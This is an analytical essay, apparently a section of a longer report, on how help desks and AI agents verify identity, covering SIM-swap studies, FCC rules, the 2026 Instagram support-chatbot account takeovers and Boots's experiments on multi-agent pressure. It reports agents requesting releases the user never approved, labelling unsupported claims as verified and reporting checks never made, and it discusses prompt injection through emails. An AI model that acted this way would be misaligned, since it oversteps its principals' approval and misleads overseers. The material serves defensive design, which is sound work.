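A company could borrow the focus on behaviour. It may take thousands of calls to estimate how often an agent lets in impostors, but a few dozen logs are enough to tell whether it checks callers before resetting their passwords. The Act also has a sensible way of handling shared weaknesses. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, and the government can suspend it if a vehicle breaks traffic law. After one serious failure, a company could likewise stop every copy of an agent from resetting passwords.

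The analogy is weaker in other ways. Careful and competent driving was already the legal benchmark for people, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, and driving examiners have long experience of judging it, but help desk workers have no equivalent of a driving test. The draft principles for vehicles also don't cover wrongful refusals. A car that won't start a safe journey annoys its owner, who can buy another make, but an employee who is wrongly refused can't choose a different help desk.

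Failures are also easier to measure in driving than at a help desk. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, an American self-driving taxi company, which found that its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and a serious crash is hard to miss. A help desk doesn't know how many impostors have called, because those who succeed may go unnoticed.

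Most importantly, a car's good record over millions of miles is decent evidence about the next million on similar roads, because rain and potholes don't change in response to the car's weaknesses. But pretexters look for whatever the gatekeeper misses and tell each other when they find it, so a company would have to keep repeating its tests with new scripts.

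## How much can external verification carry, and how does it fail?

External verification is attractive because the result depends less on how convincing the caller sounds. A pretexter who doesn't have a security key can't produce one by changing his story. But how much a check reduces this dependence varies greatly from one check to another. Strong checks also often have a weaker fallback for people who have lost a phone or forgotten a password, and impostors prefer to use the fallback.

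### What does an impostor need to beat each check?

The table runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest.

| Check | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|
| Personal facts, such as a date of birth | Public records, or data from an old breach |
| Account history, such as the last payment | A look at the records, or a way to add to them |
| Code sent to a registered device | Control of the phone number or inbox, or an owner who reads out the code |
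| Call back to the number on file | Control of the number, or an accomplice who answers it |
| Approval by a second person | A story that also convinces the approver, or an approver who doesn't look |
| Documents and face comparison | A forged or borrowed document and a passable likeness |
| Security key | The key itself, or a way to register a new one |

Personal facts are weak proof of identity because their owner has already given them to banks, employers and landlords, and can't change a date of birth after it leaks. Clorox's fallback question about the manager's name belongs in this group. Account history seems stronger because in principle only the customer and the company know when the last payment arrived, but an outsider may be able to add an entry to it, as the phone companies found.

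A code sent to a registered phone or email address tests whether the requester controls that phone or inbox now. An impostor can take over the number, or call the owner, pose as the bank's fraud team and ask for the code. In the second case, he has to deceive the customer instead of the clerk, and the customer probably has less training.

A call back to the number on file is usually harder to beat, because the real owner picks up and can say she never asked for a reset. It fails if the impostor has taken over her number, or if an accomplice answers, as happens in the hardest level of the SEA benchmark.

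How much a second person's approval helps depends on what that person knows. Suppose a clerk believes 40 percent of impostors. If an approver also speaks to each caller and independently believes 40 percent, only 16 percent get through. If the approver relies on the clerk's summary, the figure stays close to 40 percent. The tax agency managers who approved a password change on an employee's word were relying on a secondhand account in the same way.

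People are surprisingly bad at matching a photograph to a face they don't know, even though this check feels much more solid. White, Kemp and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014). When the officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students, and longer experience didn't help. Some officers were very accurate, though, so a company could choose staff for this skill, unlike lie detection, at which people hardly differ.

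A security key is a device that answers a mathematical challenge from a website, using a secret that never leaves the key. A passkey does the same job from a phone or computer. The browser lets the key answer only the site where the owner registered it, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse, and the owner has no code to read out to a caller. An impostor has to steal the key, take control of a computer where the owner is already logged in, or persuade someone to register a new key in the owner's name. The last is a help desk request, so a clerk again has to judge whether it comes from the owner.

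### Fifty calls to phone companies

The best test of these checks in practice involves SIM swaps. A SIM card ties a phone number to a device, and a customer whose phone breaks may need to move the number to a new card. An impostor who persuades the phone company to move a victim's number to a new card receives the victim's calls and texts, including any verification codes and callbacks.

In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how five American carriers handled such requests. They made up ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each at every carrier, then used each of the 50 accounts for at least a week to build up a record of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service from other phones, said their service kept cutting out, and asked to switch to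 a new SIM card they already had.

The assistants acted as though they knew only the customer's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a security question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten, then waited for the next question. They didn't plead, fake the caller ID or ask for a manager. After each apparent success, the team put the new card in another phone and made test calls to confirm that the number had moved.

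| Carrier | Successful swaps (of 10) | Passed on recent calls | Passed on last payment | Passed no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **39** | **21** | **9** | **9** |

The overall success rate was 78 percent, but the 50 calls really tested five procedures, and the three largest carriers failed every time.

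Checks based on recent payments and calls failed because the attacker could create the records himself. He can buy a refill card in a shop and top up the victim's account, which required no proof of identity, so that he knows the date and amount of the last payment. He can also trick the victim into ringing a number he chose, then give the details of that call. On four calls, representatives accepted details of an incoming call, which an attacker can create by ringing the victim himself.

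T-Mobile asked for only the last four digits of one recently dialled number. If a customer had dialled 20 different numbers, a random guess would work about once in 500 tries, but someone who had chosen one of those numbers, for example by getting the customer to call it, would not need to guess.

In these 30 calls, the representatives asked a security question and got a correct answer. A more suspicious representative might have wondered about the earlier failures, but one who simply followed the procedure would have made the same decision. Clorox, by contrast, alleges that the desk had a procedure and ignored it.

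### One right answer after several wrong ones

The big carriers had better checks. T-Mobile's representatives asked first for a PIN, then for a code sent to the customer's phone, and only then about recent calls. The assistants failed the first two checks, but passing the third was enough. In every call where the assistants passed any check, they passed exactly one.

In a hypothetical example, an impostor has a 1 percent chance of passing the PIN check, 5 percent for the code and 60 percent for the call history, while a genuine customer has a 90 percent chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the rule for combining them affects security more than any single check does.

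| Checks the caller must pass | Impostors let in | Genuine customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 62% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.03% | 27% |

A carrier might like the lenient rule in the first row because it leaves hardly any customers unhappy. When a caller needs to pass only one check on a list, adding a third check makes the list weaker. The middle row appears to offer a much better tradeoff, but it is probably too optimistic, because a customer who has lost her phone will fail several checks at once.

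Some representatives also helped callers with the answers. One at AT&T told the caller the month of the last payment, then let the caller guess the day and indicated whether each guess was closer. A caller who halves the range each time needs about five guesses to find the day. At US Mobile, representatives read out the full billing address in three calls and parts of the address or email in several others. The representatives presumably thought they were helping a customer remember. They could do this only because they could see the account details before verifying the caller.

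The nine swaps in the last column of the carriers' table needed no correct answer. Tracfone and US Mobile had no question that the simulated attacker could answer, but their representatives went ahead anyway, six times at Tracfone and three times at US Mobile, and some forgot to ask. The computer systems allowed the change regardless, so only an instruction to staff required them to identify the caller. Lee and colleagues recommend more training but stress that it isn't enough without technical safeguards, which is consistent with the poor record of training elsewhere.

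The study probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Tracfone and US Mobile looked more secure partly because most of their questions were about facts in public records, which the assistants had to pretend they hadn't looked up. But the results cover prepaid accounts in 2019. A small trial of contract accounts, one at each of three carriers, suggested that some may have had stronger checks. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers.

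Prepaid accounts were still a large target, with about 77 million connections in the United States, or 21 percent of the total. Many prepaid customers have low incomes. In September 2019, the researchers opened one more account at each carrier and asked what extra protection they could add. None offered any beyond what the researchers had already set up.

### What a stolen number opens

A SIM swap is serious because so many other gatekeepers rely on the phone number. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that sent login codes by text. At 17 of them, someone who controlled the number could get in without knowing the password, because the site would text one code to reset the password and another to complete the login. Both codes check only that the person controls the number. Nine of the 17 companies left the problem unfixed after the researchers had tried to tell them, according to the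 published version of the study (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020).

Another ten sites recommended a strong method, such as an app that generates codes, but also suggested text messages or personal questions as a backup. An attacker could ignore the app and choose the backup.

NIST proposed phasing out codes sent by text in 2016, but a year later it called them "restricted" instead, meaning allowed but with known risks. Many Instagram users discovered in 2026 that these codes are still much better than nothing.

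### What may staff accept as proof?

In 2007, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tightened its rules on what phone companies could disclose, after data brokers had posed as customers to obtain and sell the customers' call records. The rule, 47 CFR 64.2010, limits what staff may treat as proof of identity, which leaves less to their impression of the caller.

Under the text published by FindLaw, a company may disclose call details over the phone only if the caller first gives a password. The company can't prompt for that password with questions about easily found biographical facts or about the account. Without a password, it must mail the records to the address on file or call the number on file. In a shop, the customer must show valid photo ID that matches the account.

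The rule also lets a company offer a backup method for customers who forget their password, but the backup can't rely on the forbidden facts either. When someone changes a password, a backup answer or an address, the company must tell the customer at once, and it can't send the notice to the new address. This stops an impostor who redirects a customer's post from intercepting the warning.

Under one exception, the company may discuss particular calls with a caller who can describe them without help. That is reasonable when the caller can gain only a conversation about calls he already knows of. The carriers in the Princeton study accepted the same knowledge as grounds for a SIM swap, which hands over the whole number.

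They could do so because the rule restricted only the disclosure of records, and moving a number to a new card doesn't disclose any. A caller who couldn't get a list of recent calls by giving a billing address might still use that address to take over the number and receive all future calls. The rule protected the call records that pretexters had wanted in 2007, but by 2019 they wanted control of the number itself.

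The FCC (2021) proposed rules to address SIM swaps and port-out fraud. In port-out fraud, the impostor opens an account at another carrier in the victim's name and has the victim's number transferred there. The final rules, in the FCC's *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023), cite the Princeton findings and address most of the weaknesses they exposed.

| Weakness in the 2019 tests | Requirement in the 2023 rules |
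|---|---|
| Carriers accepted recent calls, payments, and account or personal facts | Carriers may not rely on any of these to approve a SIM change |
| Callers could fail several checks and try another | Carriers must have a procedure for failed attempts |
| Staff could see and reveal the answers | Staff can't see customer records until the caller has passed |
| Customers had no extra protection to switch on | Carriers must offer a free lock that blocks SIM changes |

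Carriers also have to notify the customer before changing a SIM card, while the old card still works. AT&T objected that customers would start ignoring these notices. The FCC replied that customers rarely change SIM cards, so few would receive enough notices to start ignoring them. People are more likely to ignore phishing alerts from I.T. staff who send them constantly.

The FCC gave carriers considerable discretion. It declined to require approval by two employees, compliance with NIST's guidelines, or any fixed list of methods, partly because a published list would help fraudsters prepare. It also allowed codes sent by text but urged carriers to combine them with another method. Such a code makes some sense for a SIM change, because an impostor who can already read the victim's texts has little to gain from a swap. But a customer who has lost their phone can't receive the code.

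The industry's trade association asked about an exception for travellers who couldn't remember their PIN, which would have let staff use the forbidden facts to verify them. The FCC refused because any impostor could claim to be travelling.

It isn't clear how much these rules have achieved. In July 2024, the FCC postponed compliance with all of them until the White House budget office had reviewed their paperwork requirements (tlp.law, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024). T-Mobile nevertheless reports that successful swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99 percent since 2022, after it strengthened its account security (Keverenge, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*, 2026).

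If that is right, better checks have achieved far more than training staff to spot impostors ever has. But T-Mobile has a strong reason to want good news, since it paid $33 million after a SIM swap cost one customer $38 million in cryptocurrency. Like breach counts, the figure leaves out failed attempts. It also doesn't show how many impostors went to another carrier or how many genuine customers had trouble replacing a broken phone.

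The 2023 rules would fill some of those gaps. They require carriers to record how many SIM changes people requested, how many succeeded or failed, and how many successful ones were fraudulent, and to keep those records for at least three years. Few gatekeepers count their requests this carefully. But a failed request might come from an impostor or from a customer who forgot her PIN. Carriers also have to show the FCC the numbers only if it asks.

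### Was Instagram's chatbot tricked?

The Instagram takeovers of 2026 involved a different kind of missing check. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support helped people who were locked out of their accounts. A user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that didn't match the one on the account, but it sent the link to whatever address the user gave.

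Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and switched off the tool the same day. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* puts the total at 20,225 accounts and notes that a filing in Maine dates the incident to 17 April. SecurityWeek points out that the true number may be smaller. Meta counted every account where someone had reset the password through the tool, two-factor authentication was off and an outsider had probably got in. The real owners may have made some of those resets.

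Journalists mostly described this as a chatbot falling for a trick. In the video that Krebs on Security describes, the attacker used a VPN to appear near the victim's home town, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the victim's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address. The attacker typed the code back and could then choose a new password.

The code proved only that the attacker could read his own email, although it made the exchange look secure. This was like checking a caller's identity by ringing a number he has just given you.

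The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* blames the assistant for treating whoever it was talking to as the account's owner. Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code, which failed to compare the addresses. These explanations imply different remedies. If the chatbot was able to refuse the request but misjudged it, a more sceptical model or better instructions might have stopped the attack. If Meta is right, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links, and a more sceptical model would not have helped.

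The videos seem to fit Meta's explanation better. The attacker told no elaborate story and overcame no objections, and The Next Web itself says the attacker used the VPN to get past Instagram's automated protections. Comparing two email addresses takes no judgment, so a sensible designer would not leave it to a conversation.

But Meta's description of the tool favors Meta. To the person who lost an account, the assistant and the code behind it were one recovery system, which gave the account to a stranger. Somebody also chose to let the assistant start a password reset without making sure the check would run first. Tracfone and US Mobile had made much the same mistake with human staff.

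The accounts also differ on a technical point that affects the fix. Meta says the system sent links to an address that wasn't on the account. In the press version, the assistant first added the attacker's address to the account. If so, checking the address against the account afterward would have found a match. Meta says it will check the address against existing account information before any reset begins, which should work as long as a newly added address doesn't count as existing information.

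Some human agents would have verified the caller's identity before adding an address, as The Next Web claims, but others would not have. Nine of the representatives in the Princeton study didn't verify callers properly, and Clorox says the people on its help desk didn't either. The assistant was worse than a human agent mainly because thousands of people could use the same gap before anyone noticed.

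Meta and the hackers agree that the attack failed on accounts with two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security says even a code sent by text, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have stopped it. The second factor protected these accounts because the reset link replaced only the password, whereas Clorox's help desk allegedly reset the second factor too.

### The way back in

Every strong check fails some genuine people, because phones break and keys get lost. T-Mobile told the FCC that customers commonly lose or forget what they need to identify themselves and so fail several times in a row, which is also how an impostor behaves.

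Suppose a help desk sends a code to each caller's registered phone, and no impostor can intercept it. Of 1,000 callers, ten are impostors, and about 50 of the 990 genuine callers have lost their phones. The desk must decide how to handle callers who say they can't receive the code. In the table, each alternative check wrongly refuses 5 percent of the genuine callers who use it. All the table's numbers are invented except the passport officers' 14 percent.

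| If a caller has no phone, the desk | Impostors let in (of 10) | Genuine callers refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 50 |
| Asks personal questions that half of impostors can answer | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Compares a face with photo ID, as well as passport officers do | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

The desk checks about 95 percent of genuine callers by the strong method, using codes, and asks the rest personal questions instead. All ten impostors will ask for the personal questions, and half of them will get in. A company that tested only its codes would miss these failures because the impostors never had to beat a code.

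NIST's current digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, are meant to keep recovery from becoming the easy way into an account. They allow four recovery methods: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address the organisation has already confirmed, help from a contact the user chose in advance, and a repeat of the original identity check. To recover an account that normally requires two factors, the user needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code and a working authenticator, or a new identity check. The organisation must also notify the user whenever someone recovers the account.

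Sending two codes helps only if the routes are independent. If one code goes by text and the other by email, but the email password can be reset by text, an attacker who takes over the phone number through a SIM swap can get both. A help desk can't easily see this weakness because it is in the email provider's recovery process.

A delay also protects the fallback by giving the real owner time to object. The FCC considered making carriers wait 24 hours before every SIM change but decided against it after the industry pointed out that someone with a broken phone would spend a day unable to call anyone, including the emergency services. If ten of 1,000 requests came from impostors, 990 genuine customers would each wait a day. Lee and colleagues had suggested a delay only after failed attempts. If 5 percent of genuine customers failed, about 50 would wait. The FCC didn't require that either,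 but it lets carriers use delays where they think fraud is a risk. The narrower delay seems justified for something as valuable as a phone number, provided the carrier sends notice somewhere the owner will see it.

Some people are also more likely than others to fail strong checks. Someone who has left a violent partner may have a phone on the partner's account but no access to the account's password or email. US law lets survivors separate their line from a shared account, and the FCC's rules exempt those requests from the usual account lock and notice, which might otherwise alert the partner. The carrier still has to confirm that the person uses the line, and may need to try several methods.

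A later FCC proposal shows the same conflict before an account opens. To reduce robocalls, it could require carriers to collect much more information from customers before starting or renewing service. *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* (Sood, 2026) reports that privacy advocates and survivors' groups fear the proposal would make it harder for abuse survivors to get or keep a phone. The average false refusal rate could stay very low even if nearly everyone wrongly refused were an abuse survivor.

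Instagram will face a version of this problem when it repairs its tool. Sending reset links only to the address on file will stop the 2026 attack, but it will also lock out anyone who has lost access to that inbox. Krebs on Security quotes another security site as saying that, before the assistant arrived, recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. People who have lost their inbox will still need another way to prove who they are, and impostors will then try to exploit it.

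## What should be left to the model's judgment?

A company could try to take the decision away from the model altogether. If the software that resets passwords requires a response from the phone on file, it makes no difference how charming the caller is, what time he calls, or how often he has already called. The company can also read and test such a rule, which is much harder to do with a model's reasons for believing someone.

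But a check tests only what it was designed to test. A bank customer who thinks she is helping the fraud squad may log in with her own security key and send her savings to a "safe account". She passes every identity check because she is the customer. A payroll manager who is about to leave may download the entire staff's bank details, and the system allows it because her job sometimes requires large downloads. When a stranger in a chat window says she is a nurse, the model has nothing to look up.

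Judgment might catch some of these cases, but it is too unreliable to overrule a failed check, so the model should use it only to ask for more proof. Suppose a check lets through 2 percent of impostors, and the model misjudges 40 percent of impostors as genuine. If the model can waive the check for callers it judges genuine, about 41 percent of impostors get in. If it can only ask for more proof from callers who have already passed, no more than 2 percent get in, however often it misjudges them. A model that asks for more proof too often could still waste a lot of genuine callers' time, so the company should track how often it does so.

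### When an agreement passes for permission

Boots tested how well a model distinguishes identity, evidence and permission when another agent pressures it. A coordinating agent prepared a short briefing with help from agents that researched, verified claims and published the result. Separate software held the evidence and the record of what the user had approved, and the agent applying the pressure could not change either.

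In 60 matched pairs of conversations, the coordinator first agreed to prepare the briefing and have it reviewed. Another agent later proposed releasing it outside the organisation, which the user had not approved. In one version, the agent asked the coordinator to consider the proposal on its merits, and in the other it appealed to the earlier agreement. The coordinator requested the unauthorised release in 26 cases (43.3 percent) without the appeal and in 58 (96.7 percent) with it. Its conclusions about the facts were always correct and properly supported, so a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong.

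In a similar comparison, a claim to be the "verification coordinator" made no difference. But the model requested the release without the user's approval in all 60 cases even when nobody claimed authority, so the rate couldn't rise. The result therefore doesn't show that the model resists claims of authority.

Proof of identity didn't solve the problem either, because every sender in these experiments was who it claimed to be. In a separate set of 80 attacks, unauthorised requests rose from 47.5 to 76.25 percent when the model could also see where each report came from. Boots doesn't establish why, though showing the sources may have made the request look more official.

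The rate fell to 15 percent when the model received trusted results from evidence checks and instructions to compare each action with what the user had approved. With that help, it also completed all 80 legitimate tasks, half of which required an approved action, so it wasn't just avoiding action. In another comparison, agents that had only acknowledged an earlier message made an unauthorised request in just four of 60 cases, but none of them did the work, and 38 labelled unsupported claims as verified.

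Even the 15 percent did no damage, because a gateway outside the model compared each request with the user's approvals and blocked every unauthorised one. The gateway was certain to work because the approvals were correct and the attacker couldn't edit them. A real company has to make sure that both conditions hold. The forged manager approvals that got a customer $325 in store credit would also get past a gateway that relied on the same case notes.

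All of this comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks. The strongest models may overstep far less often, but the case for a gateway doesn't depend on a high rate. An agent that oversteps in 0.1 percent of 10,000 requests a year still does so ten times.

### A change of bank details

Suppose an AI agent manages a charity's accounts inbox. An email arrives from a printing company that the charity has used for years, giving a new bank account and asking for this month's £48,000 invoice to be paid into it. The work could be divided like this.

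| Stage | What the model can decide | What the system should enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | What the sender wants | An email can't change a supplier's record |
| Looking for oddities | Whether to take extra care | Every change of account needs a check |
| Checking | Which approved check to use | Contact details come from records older than the request |
| Limiting the risk | Whether to suggest a longer wait or a smaller first payment | A cap on first payments and a minimum wait |
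| Escalating | Whom to ask, and what to point out | The approver sees the original evidence |
| Paying | Nothing | Payee, account and amount match the approval |

The agent should treat the email as evidence of what somebody wants, and nothing in it as an order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, likewise gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority unless an instruction that has authority grants them some. Prompt injection can defeat a model that is supposed to follow this principle, so the agent should have no means of editing the supplier's record and should at most be able to open a change request.

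A model is well placed to spot oddities, such as an extra letter in the sender's address or an invoice that comes a week early, because it can compare the email with years of correspondence. But an impostor who has broken into the printer's real mailbox can send an email with nothing odd about it. The model may therefore add a second check when an email looks odd, but it shouldn't skip the first check because nothing looks wrong.

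OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec contains a similar example. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. That is a sensible default, but the person it asks may know only what they read in the email. They are more likely to check if the agent says "Please ring the printer on the number we have had since 2021" than if it asks "Is this all right?", which they can answer with a guess.

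The agent could reasonably choose between calling that number and asking the colleague who visits the printer every month. The system should supply the number and log the call automatically, since agents sometimes report checks they never made.

As with the fake family holiday, several matching documents may all come from the impostor. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) studied a related problem, again with Qwen3-4B. Agents treated unsupported claims as verified in 75.0 percent of cases when one publisher presented the reports, and in 78.3 percent when several publishers presented reports that depended on one another. The extra publishers had no clear effect, but this does not show that the agents resist false agreement, because they were already wrong in three-quarters of cases with a single publisher.

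Even if the printer's finance manager confirms the change by phone, the charity could send £500 first and the rest once the printer has confirmed that it arrived. The model can suggest this, but it won't if an impostor has convinced it, so the cap has to apply by default. The check on the final payment shouldn't depend on the model's judgment either. Boots recommends that the service compare the operation, the agent carrying it out and the details with the actual permission, however the model has interpreted the messages. Approval to pay £48,000 shouldn't cover £84,000, or the same sum to a different account.

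If the change later turns out to be fraudulent, correcting the supplier's record may not be enough, because by then the false account number could be in a payment schedule, a spreadsheet and another agent's notes. In Boots's follow-up, agents repaired 36 of 63 affected reports when the correction named the reports that depended on the false source, compared with 16 of 63 when it didn't. A system that logs where it copies new bank details could produce such a list automatically, but going by these figures, someone would still have to follow up the entries that weren't fixed.

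These steps work less well for the customer with the "safe account", because anyone who rings her will hear that she wants the payment to go ahead. A model might notice that she is moving all her savings to a payee she added ten minutes ago, and ask whether somebody told her to. Fraudsters can coach their victims to say no, so the bank shouldn't rely on her answer. A delay and a call from a trained staff member would give her time to reconsider. A fixed rule that holds every large first payment would catch her case, but it would also delay many house purchases. The model's judgment is useful for choosing which payments to check more closely.

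The payroll manager's case is easier. If her account can download only 20 records at a time without a colleague's approval, the model doesn't have to work out what she intends.

### What can a model do with a claim it can't check?

One user says they are a nurse and asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller. Another says he is a security researcher and asks for code that exploits a flaw in hospital software. The model has no employee records to check either claim against, and a liar could type the same message as an honest person.

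Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, says Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. The January 2026 version recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the answer can do little damage or a lot of good. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify more latitude about drug doses, although people also falsely claim such roles to get around Claude's limits.

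This replaces the question of whether the speaker is lying, which models answer badly, with a question about consequences. Suppose an answer does an amount of good *b* for each honest person and an amount of harm *h* for each dishonest one. It is worth giving if the dishonest share of senders is below:

b ÷ (b + h)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the limit on the share of liars is 10 percent, and if it is 9,999 times the benefit, the limit is one in 10,000. A painkiller dose printed in reference books can pass this test even if a fair number of the people asking are lying. Working code to attack a hospital probably can't, because a model has no way of knowing that the share of liars is so small.

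A user's claim matters only if it changes how likely the user is to mean harm, and it can lose its value once people learn that it works. Imagine that 1,000 people ask a question and 100 of them mean harm. If 450 of the honest ones truthfully say they are nurses and only ten of the 100 falsely say so, about 2 percent of the self-described nurses mean harm. If all 100 learn to make the claim, the figure rises to 18 percent, which is higher than the 10 percent among everyone who asks.

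OpenAI's rules deal most clearly with false claims to authority over the model itself. In the 2025 Model Spec, the application assigns each message a role, such as developer or user, and developers' instructions override users'. A user who types that he is the developer therefore still has only a user's authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

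The model has to decide how much weight the nurse's reason deserves. Roles don't settle this, because she isn't trying to override anyone. According to KIberblick, the revised Spec asks models to distinguish between what a user has said and what the model has inferred, and to state their assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. The model could tell the nurse that it is assuming an adult patient with healthy kidneys, which would help a real nurse and give an impostor very little.

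OpenAI says in *our approach to the model spec* that it doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. The company argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everybody. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

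Mowshowitz sees the Spec as still a set of rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. That is a weakness in guidance on unverified claims, which are difficult mainly when a plausible person asks a slightly alarming question.

The revision could also help a gatekeeper by listing manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. It also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. That should make it harder for a pretexter to get a transfer by saying it is only a drill, provided the model doesn't accept the pretexter's word as the explicit instruction.

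Both documents describe what the developers want, and a company can't rely on either as a control. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Proving it before the conversation

Developers can check some of these claims outside the conversation. The 2025 Model Spec already let OpenAI vary its rules according to facts about the user, such as age, through messages that neither developers nor users can override. A developer that had verified someone's profession could likewise tell the model in a message that an impostor in the chat window couldn't forge.

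In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security work. Individuals could apply by verifying their identity, and businesses could request access for a whole team. The programme was meant to make the models obstruct approved users' legitimate defensive work less often. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program that April for professionals whose work includes finding software flaws or testing clients' defences.

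Such programmes replace a weak claim with a stronger but still limited one. An identity document establishes a name, and an employer's confirmation may establish a profession, but neither shows that the owner of a particular server has agreed to let this person attack it. That permission is the difference between a penetration test and a crime. The model still has to consider whether each request fits the work, perhaps by asking for the agreed list of systems. A tool that can attack only the systems on that list would be safer still.

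Verification also makes lying riskier, because a developer can ban a named person more effectively than an anonymous account and can investigate what a verified user did. But the more a verified account unlocks, the more valuable it is to steal or rent.

Vetting is likely to exclude some people who deserve access. A security team at a large bank can easily prove what it does, while a student, a hobbyist who reports flaws for free or a researcher with foreign documents may struggle to. Rejecting these applicants is also a false refusal, but it won't appear in any test of the model's answers because they never get to ask it anything. A developer would need to publish how many applicants it rejects, and how many of those succeed on appeal, before anyone could judge how serious the problem is.

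The privacy objection is that the company that stores someone's questions would also know who they are. The AI Downside's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026) collected reactions on the forum Hacker News after Anthropic restricted Claude to adults and users expected identity checks to follow. Several said they would cancel their subscriptions rather than prove who they were. They were objecting to age checks on ordinary users, and people who post complaints aren't a representative sample. Security professionals get more in return for showing identity documents, but some investigate governments or criminals and have better reasons than most to avoid leaving a record.

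A developer can reduce the risk by storing only the result of a check and deleting the documents. A breach would then not expose the passport scan, but the user's questions would still be linked to a named account.

### Do strict checks create easier side routes?

Honest people who can't get through a check often find a convenient way around it, which an impostor can use too. An employee who is locked out before a deadline borrows a colleague's login. A finance assistant who can't reach the supplier records the call as made anyway. A director who is tired of waiting texts requests for urgent payments.

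This is a serious objection to a strict division of work, because impostors choose their route. Suppose ten impostors try a payment desk whose checks let in 2 percent of them, or 0.2 on average. The company introduces stricter checks that let in only 0.1 percent but are so slow that directors start approving payments by text. A fake text fools the staff 40 percent of the time. If all ten impostors learn to send texts, four get in, and the company loses 20 times as much as it did with the old checks.

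Part of the answer is technical. If payments can leave the charity's account only through the gateway, a director's text can start a request but can't release any money. The gateway has to cover every agent and every member of staff, since an agent that can't make a payment might ask another one to do it. Mowshowitz notes that under the new Model Spec, models should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, but it is better if the other agent can't make the payment either.

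The company also needs an official route for awkward cases, where the model's judgment can be very useful. A rigid script fails when the supplier doesn't answer, but a model can try another approved check, explain the delay, or find the person who can authorise an exception and send them the evidence. This can make the strict route much less irritating without letting the model bypass it. If genuine requesters usually get through in a few minutes, they have less reason to invent a shortcut. The company should record the exceptions, because a sudden rise would suggest that the normal check isn't working or that an impostor has discovered the exception route.

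This answer is fairly good for money and passwords, because a company controls the only systems that can release them. It is much weaker for information, because a researcher or a criminal whom one developer refuses can ask another company's model or download an open one. Strict vetting protects the public only if those alternatives are noticeably worse, and the developer has to keep checking whether they still are.
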